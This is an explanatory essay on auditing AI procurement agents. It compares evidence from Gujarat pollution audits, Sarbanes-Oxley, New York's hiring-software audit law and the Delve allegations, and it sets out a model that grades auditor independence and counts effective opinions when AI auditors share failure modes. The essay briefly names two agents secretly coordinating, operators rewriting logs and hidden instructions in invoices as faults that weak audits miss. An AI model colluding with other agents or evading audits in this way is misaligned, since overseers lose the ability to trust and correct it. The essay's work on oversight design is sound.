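| Relying on the vendor's report | The service stays stable and the customer does its part | Partly, since much of the agent's behaviour depends on the customer's settings | Transfers with changes |
| Sampling | Test runs are independent and resemble future work | Partly for everyday invoices, but not for attacks | Transfers with changes |
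| Materiality | The harm appears as an error in the accounts | Yes for wrong payments, but not for leaked designs | Transfers for money, fails for other harms |
| Testing the agent itself once | Similar cases always get the same treatment | No | Fails |
| Checking payments one at a time | A series of permitted payments has a permitted total | No | Fails unless the auditor also tests totals |

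## Whether a third-party auditor finds and reports the truth

An auditor who uses the right methods may still miss a fault, or find it and leave it out of the report. The manufacturer's vendor chooses and pays its own auditor, and the companies that signed the White House accord will do the same. AIUC's combined roles create a similar conflict of interest. To learn how much such conflicts distort audit reports, someone must repeat the auditors' measurements. The best evidence from such checks comes from polluting factories in India.

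### An experiment with factory auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Audit teams need a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose the certificate. But plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took the readings.

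Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half of the plants kept the old system, and the researchers made four changes for the rest:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
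2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

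Near the end, engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

The study's regression results imply these figures for all eight pollutants together:

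| Readings above the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| According to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |

Under the old system, auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the engineers found, compared with 86% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Hiring a reputable firm therefore doesn't show that the firm will be candid when the vendor is paying.

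The new system also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations.

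Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where they would have led to a serious penalty.

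The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They couldn't determine how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced all four together. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. They also warn that the engineers might start colluding with the auditors if the scheme ran longer.

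### Could an insurer copy the experiment?

An insurer that covers 500 manufacturers could similarly assign auditors to their procurement agents, pay the auditors out of premiums, and have a second firm repeat a fifth of the checks. If an auditor invented ten results and each had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none would be rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

A second firm can easily repeat some audit work on agents, such as comparing purchase orders with bank payments, and should get exactly the same answer a year later. Tests of the agent itself are harder to repeat because the agent can change, and even the same version can give different answers. To allow a repeat, the auditor would have to save the test invoices and the agent's responses, and the vendor would have to keep the old version available. Even then, a few different results wouldn't prove that the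 auditor had lied.

Assigning a new auditor every year would also waste effort, since each one would have to learn how the platform works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's books. An insurer could assign an auditor for, say, three years, as long as the vendor couldn't dismiss the auditor over an unwelcome report.

### Financial audits after Sarbanes-Oxley

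After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act put the auditors of listed companies under the supervision of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and limited the other services they could sell to audit clients. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Act didn't require it.

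Reputation doesn't always keep an auditor honest, although defenders of this system can reasonably say that a large accounting firm has one to protect, unlike a small pollution tester. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world when it approved Enron's misleading accounts.

The Act also made auditors give an opinion on larger companies' internal controls, but the smallest listed companies are exempt. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office reported that exempt companies had generally been more likely to restate their accounts, which means correcting figures they had already published. This is some evidence that the audits prevent errors, but it is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the exemption was not random, and small companies may make more accounting errors anyway. Restatements are also an ambiguous measure, since a good auditor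 can cause one by finding an old mistake.

As with the wholesaler's payment agent, compliance costs small companies the most relative to their size, which is the main argument for exempting them. Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore a precedent both for auditing large companies' controls and for exempting the companies least able to afford an audit.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City requires outside bias audits of AI software that employers use to screen applicants or decide on promotions. Under Local Law 144, employers may not use such a tool without the audit and the required notices, according to the *AEDT FAQ* from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Enforcement began in July 2023.

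The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some may not use such software and others may have concluded that the law doesn't cover the way they use it.

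Employers have a lot of room to conclude that the law doesn't apply to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit. When the researchers wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An outsider can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell what share of the covered employers they represent.

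The published results are also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said many, if not most, such tools fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

These employers had a reason to keep quiet, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help an applicant sue. The fine for breaking the law could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost much more. In an invented example, 100 employers commission audits and half get a ratio below 0.8. If 45 of those 50 keep their reports private, the public sees 50 good results and five bad ones, and gets a misleading picture of the software even if every report is honest.

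The number of audits grew, but Metaxa and co-authors (2025) knew of only 116 public audits by early November 2024. They describe extensive difficulty finding the documents and extracting the data.

The city's enforcement didn't make up for these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in 32 published audits where the city had found only one. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

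A law on auditing agents could fail in the same way if it let companies decide whether it applied to them. An agent's manufacturer could say that its buyers make the decisions and the agent only prepares them, even if the buyers approve everything within two seconds. Whoever requires the audits should therefore keep a list of the agents that need one, and have auditors send their reports directly to the insurer or regulator. Gujarat's auditors already reported to the regulator, but about 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no audit in a typical year, so someone also has to follow up on missing reports.

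### Accusations of invented SOC 2 evidence

In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates preparation for compliance audits, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and for certificates under ISO 27001, an information security standard. The whistleblower also said that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without properly testing anything, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

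Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds an accusation that Delve produced identical reports for different customers. Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Several customers have said they are moving to competitors, which shows that the accusations worried them but doesn't confirm the accusations. Both outlets describe allegations, not findings by a court or regulator.

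Delve's explanation could account for some of the similarities, since two companies that use the same cloud service may well have the same controls and describe them in the same words. But templates would not explain identical test results well, because two companies are unlikely to have made the same number of software changes and had the same exception in the same sample. A buyer who doubts a report can ask the auditor how it chose the sample and where the evidence came from. A very low price is also a warning sign, as it was in Gujarat.

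IANS points out that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

### Audit as a ritual

An audit can reveal little even if nobody fabricates anything. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditing can become a ritual. When the work is hard to inspect, auditors examine the system of controls around it, and organisations learn to produce the documents that auditors want to see. People feel reassured but learn little about the work. Staff may also neglect whatever the auditors don't measure.

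This could happen with agents. An auditor might confirm that the vendor's AI governance committee met every quarter to approve a risk register, and learn nothing about the agent's payments.

One reply is that Power's argument describes badly designed audits. Gujarat's old system was close to a ritual, since plants bought reports that neither they nor the regulator believed. After the researchers changed the incentives and had engineers repeat some of the readings, audits under the same basic rules led plants to pollute less. Examining controls can also be worthwhile, because a year without fraud doesn't show that a payment limit would stop a fraudulent payment.

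I find this reply persuasive for payments, which a second auditor can compare with the bank statement.

The case for third-party auditing is less persuasive for a claim such as "our AI governance is effective", because no engineer can arrive unannounced and measure that again. Auditors of agents can reduce the risk that an audit becomes a formality by testing claims specific enough for someone else to recheck.

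### Three grades of independence

Even an honest auditor may miss a fault, and an AI auditor may miss the same faults as the agent it examines. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three axes. The principal axis covers who controls the auditor. The substrate axis covers which technical components the auditor and agent share, such as the model, tools, safety filters and hosting. The evidence axis covers who could have altered the records.

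| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness |
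| 3 | An auditor that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Attested records, which protected hardware signs as it creates them |

If either side won't disclose its technology, the substrate grade can't exceed 1. A check that a person repeats without AI gets a substrate grade of 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three:

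g = min(P, S, E)

Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this weakest-link rule by arguing that someone who wants an undeserved favorable audit opinion needs to defeat only one axis, because a captured auditor can sign anything and altered records can support any story. An auditor appointed by a regulator scores 3 for principal independence, but its overall grade is 0 if it uses the agent's own model and believes the agent's account.

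Many existing definitions of independence are incomplete by this rule. Local Law 144's definition of an independent auditor, for example, covers only the principal axis.

### How many opinions do several auditors provide?

A vendor might offer to have nine AI auditors check its agent instead of one. If the nine tend to miss the same faults, they provide much less than nine opinions. Let *n* be the number of auditors and *r* the correlation between any two auditors' misses, from 0 if the misses are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Averaging *n* unrelated results divides their variance by *n*, but correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)r. The number of effective opinions is therefore:

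n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, three auditors provide 1.5 effective opinions and nine provide 1.8. No number of auditors can provide more than two.

Using models from different companies may help less than a buyer would hope. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation *r* of about 0.44. Those judges were rating AI-generated text, so the correlation between auditors of agents might be higher or lower.

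The formula also doesn't determine how often all the auditors will miss the same fault. Suppose each auditor misses 10% of faults and *r* is 0.44. If some faults defeat all auditors that share a component, all nine auditors will miss 4.64% of faults. If faults instead range gradually from easy to hard, all nine will miss only 0.94% for the same *r*. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the paper's calculations, raised this problem, and Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that experiments would need at least three auditors to tell the two cases apart.

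### Where the 5.9% figure comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply their model to a procurement agent whose company has an internal audit team. The team uses a second agent from the same model family and reads the provider's logs. In a group of 10,000 faults, the calculation works like this:

1. Each agent misses 10% of faults, so the procurement agent misses 1,000.
2. The model assumes that 90% of these misses have a cause that affects both agents. The auditing agent therefore misses the same 900 faults.
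3. It catches about 99 of the other 100, so its catch rate is 9.9%.
4. The internal team reports a fault that the auditing agent has caught with a probability of 0.6. About 59 of the 1,000 faults reach the report, or 5.9%.

The 90% is the share of misses with a common cause, not *r*, which happens to be close here, at about 0.89.

The 5.9% figure applies to hidden instructions and duplicate invoices. The model also includes an operator who rewrites the log and two agents that secretly coordinate. The audit detects neither, because the model assumes that finding them requires tamper-evident records. An attacker who can choose a method would use one of these two, so the worst-case result is zero.

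Other combinations give very different results:

| Auditor | Auditor's technology | Records | Grades (P, S, E) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Agent's model family | Provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0% |
| External firm | Agent's model family | Tamper-evident | 2, 0, 2 | 8.9% |
| Internal team | Different models and a fixed rule checker | Attested | 1, 3, 3 | 51.6% |
| External firm | Different models and a fixed rule checker | Attested | 2, 3, 3 | 77.3% |
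| Regulator's auditor | Different models and a fixed rule checker | Provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 0% |

The external firm that uses the agent's model family catches only 9.9% and reports 90% of that, so it reports 8.9% overall. The internal team with different technology catches 85.9% and reports 60% of that, so it reports 51.6% overall. On these assumptions, the manufacturer would gain far more by changing its internal auditors' technology than by hiring an outside firm that uses the agent's model.

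### What the numbers depend on

These percentages come from a model whose parameters Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, not from real audits, and the paper says nobody should quote them as expected detection rates for a real system. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% when the share of common misses varies from 80% to 95% and the internal team's reporting probability varies from 0.4 to 0.8.

The model also leaves out what human auditors find themselves. An accountant could catch most duplicate invoices with a short script, whichever AI model the second agent uses. The 5.9% is therefore an estimate of the second agent's contribution, not of how well internal audit works as a whole.

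The 51.6% figure depends on the assumption that only 5% of misses have a common cause when the auditor uses different technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander took this value from the top of a range for diverse safety electronics. If they use the higher value implied by the AI judges for faults that a fixed rule can't detect, the figure falls to 30.6%. That is still more than three times the external firm's 8.9%, so the comparison is less sensitive to this assumption than the exact numbers are.

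The reporting probabilities deserve at least as much scrutiny, because the model could greatly understate the effect of who pays the auditor. It assumes that an outside firm reports 90% of the faults it catches even though the audited company pays it. Gujarat's auditors worked under that arrangement and reported only 35% as many violations as the engineers found. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of those auditors may never have taken the readings, and accounting firms face more supervision. But if 35% were the right reporting probability, the external firm with different technology would score about 30% instead of 77.3%.

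The authors compared their weakest-link rule with other ways of combining the three grades, across all 64 possible combinations. Averaging the grades gave an audit too much credit in 92.2% of cases, the weakest-link rule in 26.6%, and multiplying the grades in 15.6%. Multiplying also predicted the worst case slightly better. The authors keep the weakest-link rule even so, partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis needs work.

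A more practical difficulty is that a 2 on one axis may not be worth the same as a 2 on another. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest at least 2 on every axis for high-risk uses, though they describe their minimums as placeholders. An audit that just meets this minimum scores 45.8% in the worst case. The internal team with different technology scores 51.6% but fails the minimum because its principal grade is 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. The manufacturer's insurer should ask for them too, since an overall grade of 1 can correspond to scores from 0% to 51.6%.

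The model also leaves out the cost of false alarms. An auditor that flagged every invoice would never miss a fault, but the buyers would have to check all 50,000 by hand. The paper calls for auditors who have measured their performance to report their false alarm rate alongside their detection rate.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose an experiment that would replace the chosen parameters with measurements. Researchers would plant known faults in test agents, have auditors with different degrees of shared technology look for them, and record which faults each auditor misses. This would measure how often auditors find faults, but to measure how often they report them, the researchers would also have to vary who pays the auditors, as Duflo and colleagues did.
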